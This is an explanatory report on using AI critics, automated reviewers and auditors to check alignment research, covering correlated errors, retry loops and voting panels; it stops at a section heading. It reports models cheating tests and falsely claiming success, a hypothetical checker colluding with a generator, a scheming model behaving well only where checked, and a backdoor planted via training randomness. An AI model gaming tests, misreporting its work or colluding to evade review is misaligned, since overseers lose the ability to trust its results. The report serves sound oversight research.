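# Using AI critics and automated reviewers to check AI alignment research

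## What is checked, and what does the checking

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code editor, now do a growing share of it. They write code, run experiments and draft papers. People cannot read all of this work to find its mistakes, so researchers have begun to hand part of the checking to other AI systems. In this report, the *generator* is the model or agent that produced a piece of work, and a *checker* is any AI system that looks for flaws in it.

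### From proofs to safety assessments

Some alignment research is easy to check and some is close to impossible. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success and an answer that experts reliably agree on, while a fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can spot a bus in a photograph, for example, though few people could write down a rule for what counts as one. A *hard-to-supervise* task is a fuzzy one on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a second opinion will often repeat the mistake in the first.

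Mathematical proofs can be checked more precisely than most research. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that, under certain assumptions, the honest side can always win a debate between two AI systems. She can write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean establishes that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that this statement may differ from the claim the researcher meant to prove. They cite a group of research agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, and a theorem in kinetic theory that held only trivially, because a class of functions in it contained only zero. A reader still has to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

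One example of a training method to check is weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. Researchers score the method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it recovers. Anyone with the code and data can recompute that score, but it is much less clear whether a high score means that the method will work on a model more capable than its human supervisors.

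Experiments also involve many small decisions. In automated red teaming, for example, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and what to report. The result can be misleading even if each of these choices is defensible.

Evaluations, the standing tests of how a model behaves, are hard to check because a test may not measure what it is supposed to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which the model under test can read. That flaw is easy to spot, but it is far harder to notice that models are passing an honesty test for some reason other than honesty.

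Conceptual arguments have no experiment to rerun. One example is the claim that a model that has behaved honestly in every test so far will stay honest once it is capable enough to fool its testers. Experiments on present models cannot settle this, and experts disagree about it.

The broadest thing to check is a *safety assessment*, an overall estimate, based on many research results, of how likely a model is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each present evidence that the next model is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are treated as independent. But if they all assume the same unproven theory of how models come to behave as they do, the risk is much higher than it looks, even though a reviewer could find no mistake in any single paper.

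### Why people cannot check it all

Human reviewers missed many errors even before AI agents began writing research papers. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training the reviewers helped little.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers first appear, have about doubled in two years. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the count for September 2024 as 20,569, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 for October 2026. The cap, which Boboris announced for arXiv, limits each submitter to two new papers per month and took effect on 1 October 2026.

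These totals cover all papers, and nobody knows how many of them AI systems produced. But the timing suggests that AI contributed to the growth. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent do the analysis and write the first draft, found that growth sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after the release of models that can work alone for long periods. The number of papers outside computer science has since been 17% above its earlier trend. The AI category did not show a similar jump, perhaps because it was already growing by 47% a year. So the surge is good evidence about research in general but only indirect evidence about alignment research.

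The conferences meant to filter this output are already stretched. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. If each paper has three reviewers, each reviewer would have more than four papers to read on average.

Gusev and Bernal Neira met the same problem when they used AI to produce research. They gave groups of commercially available agents a topic, mostly in optimisation theory or the physical sciences, along with a folder of papers and an instruction to keep going. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, which makes reviewing slower because people can reject obvious rubbish quickly but have to read plausible work.

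### Three kinds of checker

A *critic* is a model that points out specific flaws in a piece of work. It typically receives a question and an answer, such as a block of code or a short solution, and returns a remark like "this loop skips the last item". An *automated reviewer* reads a whole research paper and writes a review, with or without a score. For example, Google's Paper Assistant Tool offered authors submitting to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, private feedback on their manuscripts for a week in September, which the conference's reviewers did not see (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). An *AI auditor* inspects the code, logs, data or trained model behind a claim.

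The same underlying model can fill all these roles, but it gets different material in each. The material matters because a paper can be flawless as a document and still report things that never happened. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) collects ICLR 2027 submissions and preprints whose captions describe the results as placeholders. One abstract reports success rates of 100.0% and 90.6% at proving theorems, while the caption of the corresponding table reads "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah does not say that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive. Any checker that reads the full paper can catch this, and Shah's first pass was an automated search. Without the caption, the text would have given no sign that the numbers were not measurements.

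Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which automated verifiers with access to execution logs detected nearly all of the execution failures that the experimenters had injected, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code. Outside auditors often have no logs to read, however, and may have only the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

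### One leaked test, three checkers

Suppose, for example, that a team reports that its new training method halves deception. The team tested the model on 500 written scenarios in which it could gain something by lying. The model lied in 100 of them before training and 50 afterwards. Unknown to the team, 300 of the scenarios were also in the training data. On those 300, the number of lies fell from 60 to 11. On the 200 new scenarios, it fell from 40 to 39. Almost all of the improvement came from the model learning the answers to scenarios it had trained on.

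A critic that sees only the paragraph stating a result can check the arithmetic, such as whether 50 is half of 100. It may well also flag a possible overlap between the training and test data, but it can't check whether there is one. The same concern applies to nearly every result in machine learning, so a busy reader will probably dismiss it.

An automated reviewer has more information than the critic. According to the methods section, the team drew both sets of scenarios from one public collection, and the section mentions no step for removing duplicates. An appendix reports a second test, by other people, on which the improvement nearly vanishes. Together, these details give the reviewer enough reason to suspect that the two sets overlap and to demand a count of the shared scenarios. If the team left both details out of the paper, the reviewer would be no better able to spot the problem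 than the critic.

An auditor with the data files can search the training set for each test scenario, find the 300 matches and recompute the result on the other 200. With only the code, it could find the line that samples both sets from the same file. With only the trained model, it could enter the first half of a test scenario and see whether the model completes the rest word for word, which would suggest memorisation. These checks all depend on the auditor looking for a leak, and a search for exact matches will miss reworded scenarios.

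Checking files also can't settle every part of the claim. Even if the data had been clean, someone would still have to judge whether lying in 500 written scenarios is good evidence about deception in real use. Hard-to-supervise questions like this come up throughout safety assessments.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose now that a checker screens 1,000 papers for this one flaw, and that 50 of them have it.

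| | Checker reports a leak | Checker reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data leaked | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Test data clean | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that a checker finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its reported flaws that are real, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The other 60 reports are *false alarms*. Neither number means much alone. For example, a checker that flags every paper has perfect recall.

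Precision also depends on how common the flaw is. If only 5 of the 1,000 papers had leaked data, the same checker would find 4 of them and raise about 63 false alarms, for a precision of 6%. A tool that looks useful on a test set with many errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms when most of the work is sound.

Making a checker more cautious about flagging problems usually reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real problems. NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, used a detector of AI-written text to screen its position papers, which authors had to write largely by themselves. The detector normally judges passages of 250 to 350 words. To avoid accusing people over a small amount of AI text, the organisers reran it on passages of about 100 words, and the share of submissions with at least 90% of their passages flagged dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. On ten papers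 that ChatGPT had written, recall at that threshold fell from 100% to 70%. The organisers accepted the loss, which is reasonable when a false alarm can get an author's paper rejected. In safety research it is probably better to accept more false alarms, since a missed flaw could help a dangerous model into use, while a false alarm takes up an hour of a researcher's time. This is true only up to a point, because people stop reading alarms that are nearly always false.

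Measuring recall requires a full list of the real flaws, and nobody has one for ordinary research. Experimenters therefore often insert known flaws, called *planted errors*, into a piece of work to see whether a checker finds them. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones generators make unprompted.

### What could go wrong with the check

A checker that scores well on planted errors might still fail on real work if it tends to miss the same errors as the generator. In the leaked test example, the generator may have overlooked the overlap because models with its training tend not to think of it. A checker with similar training may then overlook it too.

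The checker might also notice the leak and pass the paper anyway, because that benefits the generator or both of them. This would be *collusion*, and adding more checkers of the same kind might not prevent it. Could checkers and generators collude, and would they?

The last question is whether critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and how often they convince people of flaws that don't exist. A critic may describe a flaw correctly to a researcher who doesn't understand the explanation, or it may persuade her to give up a sound result by confidently raising a false alarm.

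## Arguments on whether flaws are easier to find than to avoid

The case for AI critics rests on the idea that finding a flaw is easier than avoiding one. If so, a critic no more capable than the generator can still catch many of the generator's mistakes, and people can use it to supervise work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic, is a prominent defender of this view. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks checking is usually much harder than it looks.

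How convincing these arguments are depends on the work being checked. Two examples from opposite ends of the range are the Lean proof about debate between AI systems and a claim that models which pass a certain honesty test will also be honest in deployment.

### The case for relying on critics

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. In computer science, the class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P contains those that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. A likely example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that meet a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations to try, but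 checking a proposed answer only requires reading the list once.

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that checking work is also easier than producing it far outside mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. In research, he gives the example of NeurIPS, where a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

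That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and both be wrong if they share a blind spot.

Leike concedes that none of this proves that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, but he adds a stronger argument. If it were not, a person who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, and research by humans alone would be hopeless too. Anyone who hopes for a human solution therefore already assumes that people can recognise one. However, this argument only requires that good work wins out eventually, and bad work may convince people for years before that happens.

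His requirements are also fairly modest. The AI system he wants to build first only has to speed up alignment research, and people can discard whatever they can't evaluate, so a check that rejects some good work would still be useful.

Leike proposes recursive reward modelling for work that people can't judge unaided. People first train a model on a task they can judge, such as pointing out errors in short texts. Its critiques help them judge a harder task, and they train a model for that task on those judgements. When the critiques become hard to judge, another model can critique them. For example, a generator might write a 40-page argument, and a critic might flag step 17 for assuming the conclusion. If a second critic responds that step 17 follows from step 9 alone, the researcher has to read only those two steps instead of 40 pages.

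Using critics to check other critics works only while each level is easier to judge than the one below. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the lowest level at OpenAI and suggest training "critiquers of critiquers". They also give an example where the next level might not be easier to judge. A question about how to solve climate change leads to hard questions in economics, which may in turn depend on the effects of climate change.

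A model may also be right without being able to show it. It might write code that relies on a certain number being prime, and a critic could disprove this only by finding a divisor, which can be extremely hard. Leike answers that a critic can still point out the missing evidence, and people can then reject the code. This means rejecting some correct work, but he thinks that is acceptable in alignment research.

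The Lean proof suits this approach almost perfectly, because a critic only has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. A critic of the honesty claim might object that the test scenarios look so artificial that a model could tell them apart from real use. Anyone can understand that objection, but it's much harder to judge whether it is serious enough to invalidate the claim.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

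In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth replies that the analogy with NP doesn't show how often checking is easy, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

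Several commenters on the essay objected that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program and can send back any that doesn't obviously stop. This is the same policy as Leike's, and it has the same weakness, which is that it doesn't address the dangerous cases, where the work looks fine.

One participant raised a better objection, arguing that it is hard to tell whether software has a security hole but easy to confirm a correct report of one, and that AI critics would supply the reports. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

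Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice flaws they can't recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He pointed to juries, which may fail to follow a lawyer who correctly exposes a hole in the other side's case. His opponent replied that such disputes can be settled in software, because someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by attacking the program. I find this convincing for software, but it doesn't apply as well to the honesty claim, because nobody can demonstrate before deployment that a model will behave differently in deployment.

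A critic's claim that an argument has a flaw is also easier to check than a claim that the argument has none that are serious. The second claim covers every possible objection and usually comes with nothing comparable to check. Researchers can often confirm reported flaws one by one, which lets them measure the critic's precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) but not its recall (the share of real flaws that it reports). If a critic lists 20 weaknesses in the honesty test and the researchers fix them all, they still don't know whether the critic missed others.

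Lean is valuable because it can rule out one class of error completely. When it accepts a proof, the proof has no invalid steps, not even ones that nobody thought to look for.

Leike himself expects reviewers to have trouble with work designed to deceive them. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model. A reviewer who didn't know about this attack would approve the training code. When reviewers can't safely run code before checking it, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

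### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

A critic might also detect that an answer is bad and still fail to tell people why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues trained five language models of different capability, mainly on summarising one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Each model learned to *generate* an answer, to *discriminate* by judging whether an answer has flaws, and to *critique* an answer by describing a flaw.

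To put the three abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of picking one:

- Pick at random, which gives the model's ordinary quality as a generator.
- Pick the answer that the model's own verdict favours.
- Have the model write critiques, let people judge which of them are valid and how severe the flaws are, and pick the answer that comes off better.

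Suppose that 60% of answers picked at random are flawless, compared with 70% of those picked by verdict and 65% of those picked by critique. The gap would then be 10 percentage points between verdict and random picking, 5 between critique and random picking, and 5 between verdict and critique.

| Gap | Example | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Generator to discriminator | 70 − 60 = 10 points | The model can tell which of its answers are poor |
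| Generator to critique | 65 − 60 = 5 points | Its critiques help people choose the better answer |
| Critique to discriminator | 70 − 65 = 5 points | It detects more than its critiques get across |

In the experiments, verdicts and critiques both beat random picks, except where a model could not do the task at all. The gap between discriminator and critique was positive (verdicts did better) for summaries and satisfiability puzzles, and negative (critiques did better) for adding six-digit numbers and reading comprehension. Critiques can do better because someone checks them and discards the false ones, while verdicts get no such help. For the puzzles and other artificial tasks, a program did the checking. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as the models improved, but on reading comprehension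 it moved the other way.

A positive gap can have causes other than a model detecting specific flaws and not reporting them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator might identify who wrote an answer from its style, and score it lower because that person's answers tend to be worse. For summaries, the measurement also used human ratings as the ground truth, although the same study found that people miss flaws in summaries.

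Leike, a co-author, reported later in 2022 that the team had since tried simple tasks and a purpose-built set of coding problems without finding a clean example of the gap. He was encouraged that the gap was so small but worried that it did not shrink in larger models. These measurements come from models trained to imitate human critiques, without the reinforcement learning used on later models, so I would not use them to estimate the gap in a current model.

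If a model rejects a step in a Lean proof but can't say why, the missing explanation does little harm because Lean can check the step. But if the model gives an honesty test a low rating without a reason, people have no objection to evaluate, although they can still examine the test more closely.

### The person who reads the critique

Wentworth's other objection concerns the people involved. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

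Wentworth thinks that in alignment we would be the client. He imagines a boss who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, but the answer has nothing to do with the outcome. Nobody notices the failure, so nobody can learn from it. Choosing a better AI expert would require the knowledge that the client lacks.

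Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that flaws are normally hard to find, even when they would be easy to avoid. He believes that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could easily be, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. Similarly, he can search a paper on skull surgery for signs of fabricated data, but he can't tell from that paper alone whether its result is right.

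He also argues that if an AI system proved a certain fridge was the best one for him, he could not tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about his values. Similarly, Lean can confirm that the honest debater wins under the stated assumptions, but not that real debaters and judges meet them.

A review posted below the 2023 essay objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client who moves slowly and asks for explanations should get some benefit. Wentworth partly agrees, since he expects a client with some knowledge to do better than one with none. An AI critic could supply some of the missing knowledge. It is unclear whether people would understand what the critic tells them, but experiments with human judges can answer that for some tasks.

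Some evidence on conceptual questions is already discouraging. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* recalls how confused people still were in 2021 about who was right in a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, on how suddenly AI would take off, even though they had critiques from each side.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

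Bowkis and colleagues expect automated alignment research to contain systematic errors that survive review, even assuming the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Much of the research consists of tasks that are hard to supervise, and an agent that learns from flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws. Human researchers have the same problem, but the paper gives five reasons why the errors of AI agents should be harder to spot.

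I think the most important reason to doubt that flaws are easier to find than to avoid is optimisation pressure. Training rewards work that people approve of, so it removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a generator makes 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they would miss. If training removes nine tenths of the noticeable errors, the total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 71%. A reviewer who takes the lack of visible errors as a sign of general quality will be too confident. A comment on the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* makes the same objection to Leike's plan, that selecting for research that looks good to reviewers also selects for research that fools them.

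Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, like the revealing file name in the scheming test, so human reviewers don't think to look for them. Their outputs are more correlated than those of different people, because the agents share weights, data and training. They produce so much that a safety assessment may draw on far more results than before, with more hidden connections between them. People may be unable to follow the arguments needed to align a system much more capable than they are.

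AI critics can read any volume of work, and they might recognise kinds of mistakes that humans don't make and would overlook. But they do nothing about optimisation pressure if their own training rewards critiques that people find convincing, and a critic built on the same model as the generator may well share its errors.

Bowkis and colleagues support their case with reports on models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work on tasks beyond their abilities. But they include only misbehaviour that someone detected, so they don't measure how much goes undetected, which is what the argument is about.

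### Sound results, wrong conclusion

Checking every paper perfectly would still not be enough, because someone can combine correct results wrongly into a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure and distinguish it from an output-level failure, where a single result is wrong.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that each of the ten papers on scheming in their example reports one test. A harmless model always passes every test, and a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing each one. The researchers initially think the next model has a 20% chance of being a scheming model, and it passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only 0.25% of the time (0.55 to the tenth power), so the probability that this model is scheming falls to 0.06%.

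Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that the theory has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, each test catches a schemer half the time, and if it is wrong, a schemer passes every test. A schemer still has a 55% chance of passing any single test, but it now has about a 10% chance of passing all ten. The probability that a model is scheming after it passes all ten is therefore 2.5%, roughly forty times higher than before. More tests of the same kind could never bring it below 2.4%.

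In this example we know what the tests have in common, but in practice many of the links between results will be unknown. They can come from the agents, from biases that human reviewers share, or from common methods and assumptions. A group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that relied on it being unable to do so fails at the same time.

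A developer could base the assessment on a few key papers, which leaves fewer links between pieces of evidence to check. But if an agent picks the papers, the whole assessment depends on its choice. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on which, but someone has to think of a link before they can draw it. Critiques of critiques don't solve the problem either. In the usual form of debate, the steps form a deductive argument, so the conclusion holds if every step does. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this well.

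A Lean proof establishes its theorem on its own, but a claim that a model is honest requires combining a lot of evidence. Ten honesty tests may all use the same kind of written scenario, and they would then provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than ten.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give up the idea. Leike's optimism relies heavily on this sort of trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment, deploying a dangerous model may be what exposes the mistake. This worry seems right to me for a model that could do irreversible damage. I find it less convincing for weaker models, because developers would usually discover their dishonesty in deployment while they could still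 correct it. Developers can learn a lot from those cases, but they have to judge whether the lessons also apply to the next, more capable model.

### Judging the process and the output

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that people judge the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. An employer whose review catches accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones is safe if she has good reason to believe that the programmer isn't hiding any.

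This kind of evidence is harder to get for AI systems. One source is how a model generalises. If people can judge physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that they can trust it on level 3. However, a scheming model could defeat this test by behaving well only where people can check. Another source is transparency tools, which show what goes on inside a model.

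Bowkis and colleagues see a further problem that directly affects the honesty claim. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests, and developers can't detect this from good performance on the training task.

Carlsmith thinks that how hard research is to judge depends on its type. Work that aims to improve a number is the easiest. Much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments or mathematics keep people's judgement in check, and he thinks humanity has a good record there. Conceptual research, like philosophy or predictions about the future, can only be judged by thinking about it, and he thinks the record there is much worse. He would therefore automate the empirical part first and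 use it to study how to check the rest, for example by running many experiments on critics and on how models generalise.

This order is sensible, but a single claim often involves both kinds of work. For example, how often a model lies in a test is an empirical question, but whether the test will still predict the behaviour of a more capable model in untried situations is largely conceptual.

By 2026 Leike had become more optimistic overall, though not about hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on these tasks and made little progress. He doesn't think this has to hold up automated alignment research, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of it. He suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times.

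Replication is a good guard against flukes. But a comment below his essay argues that closely related models may share errors of judgement, and that judgement is needed throughout a research project, from structuring the code to choosing what to plot. A model that repeats its own experiment will probably repeat its mistaken assumptions too. A different model might not, depending on how often the two make the same mistakes.

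## How often generator and critic share errors, and what that costs

Suppose a generator makes a mistake on 20% of items, and a critic would miss a mistake on 30% of items. If the critic's misses are independent of the generator's mistakes, the critic catches 70% of the flaws, and flawed work gets through on 6% of all items (30% of 20%). But items that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If the overlap were as large as the one *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured between AI judges, flawed work would get through on 13% of items, and the critic would catch only about a third of the flaws.

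### From correlation to missed flaws

The *error correlation* of two models measures how much their mistakes fall on the same items, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). To see how it affects the critic's usefulness, let G be 1 on items where the generator errs and 0 elsewhere, and let C be 1 on items where the critic would miss a flaw and 0 elsewhere. Their averages are g = 0.2 and c = 0.3. The product GC is 1 only where both models fail, so its average is the share of items on which a flaw gets through.

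The covariance of G and C is the average of their product minus g × c. The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is always 0 or 1, with average g, has a standard deviation of √(g(1 − g)). Rearranging gives:

share of items with a missed flaw = g × c + r × √(g(1 − g)) × √(c(1 − c))

The first term is the 6% that would get through if the generator and critic erred independently, and the second is the amount that shared errors add. The two square roots in the second term are 0.40 and 0.46, so a correlation of 0.39 adds about 7 percentage points.

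| Error correlation | Items with a missed flaw | Share of flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 52% |
| 0.39 | 13% | 34% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 15% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.76, all of the generator's mistakes lie in the critic's blind spots. The correlation can't go higher here because the critic is blind on more items than the generator gets wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula and gives an example showing that error rates alone don't determine how often two checkers fail together. Two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, but 5% if the first checker also makes all of the second's errors.

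Kohli measured the 0.39 correlation between judges that labelled the same items. Nobody has established the corresponding figure for a generator and a critic in alignment research, so the example shows only how much harm a correlation of that size would do.

A critic's recall depends on whose errors it looks for. At a correlation of 0.39, the critic would miss an error in 66% of the items that the generator gets wrong and in 21% of the others. Its recall is 34% on the generator's own errors, but an experimenter who planted errors in randomly chosen items would measure 70%.

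### Retrying until the critic approves

Many systems have the generator retry rejected work until the critic approves it. Suppose the critic passes 95% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, and half of all attempts are sound. Out of 1,000 attempts, 475 sound ones and 100 flawed ones pass, so 17% of the approved work is flawed. If only a tenth of attempts are sound, the same critic passes 95 sound ones and 180 flawed ones, so 65% of the approved work is flawed.

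Retrying doesn't change these percentages, but it raises the number of tasks that end with a flawed result. On the hard tasks, a single attempt usually ends in a rejection, so people at least know the task isn't done, and 18% of the time it ends in an approved but flawed result. With unlimited retries, every task ends in approval, and 65% of the results are flawed.

In theory, if a generator can retry without limit until a checker accepts its answer, its final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are correct in a single round of checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this relationship experimentally in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They paired 12 generators with the same 12 models as checkers and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. The single-round figure predicted how much each pair gained from retrying, and did so better for ten attempts than for three.

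A research programme that looks only at its average success rate can underestimate how many of its results are flawed. Suppose the generator succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so that half of all attempts are sound. After retries, 2% of the easy results and 65% of the hard ones are flawed, or 34% overall. That is twice the 17% that would be flawed if the average success rate were the same but all tasks were equally difficult.

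The calculation also assumes that the critic has an independent chance of catching the flaw on each attempt. If the generator keeps making the same mistake and the critic doesn't recognise it, the first attempt passes. If the generator reads the critic's objections, each retry also adds optimisation pressure against the critic.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers can also ask several critics and take a vote. If k votes each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. An average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

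n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. With a correlation of 0.39, nine critics are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more critics could never raise that number above 2.6, because its limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation. Halving the correlation to about 0.2 would make the nine critics equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

The formula also applies to repeated judgements by one checker. GRPO, a model training method, compares several attempts at the same prompt, each scored by a verifier. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a small Qwen model that made eight attempts per prompt. The verifier's errors within each group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight judgements were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for errors about units and other formatting but ranged from 0.38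 to 0.69 for answers whose structure the verifier had to interpret, such as fractions, square roots and intervals.

Kish's formula describes votes on a single question. When critics list specific flaws, researchers can pool the lists and check each entry instead of counting votes. Pooled reviewers find more planted errors than single reviewers do, but pooling can't recover a flaw that all of them miss.

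### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers ran into shared errors long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output counts as correct. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some engineers proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever the two agreed. These methods all rely on the versions failing independently.

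Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more.

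Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers measured the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and these shared faults were generally more obscure than the others, possibly because testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves common misconceptions. Training could filter an AI generator's mistakes in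 the same way.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programmers who never communicate should still be expected to write programs that fail on the same inputs. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, and the variance of θ measures how far they are from independence.

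Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of voting in very reliable systems. In one example, voting among five versions of a program makes failure about a hundred times rarer, but it would be more than a hundred thousand times rarer if the versions failed independently. On inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote less reliable.

Difficulty alone could also produce the correlation in the generator and critic example. Suppose a fifth of the items are hard, and the generator and critic each fail on 80% of those. On the other items, the generator fails 5% of the time and the critic 17.5%. Their overall failure rates are again 20% and 30%, and both fail on 13.5% of items, for a correlation of 0.41. This can happen without any shared training, as long as the same items are hard for both models.

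### The same experiment with AI programmers

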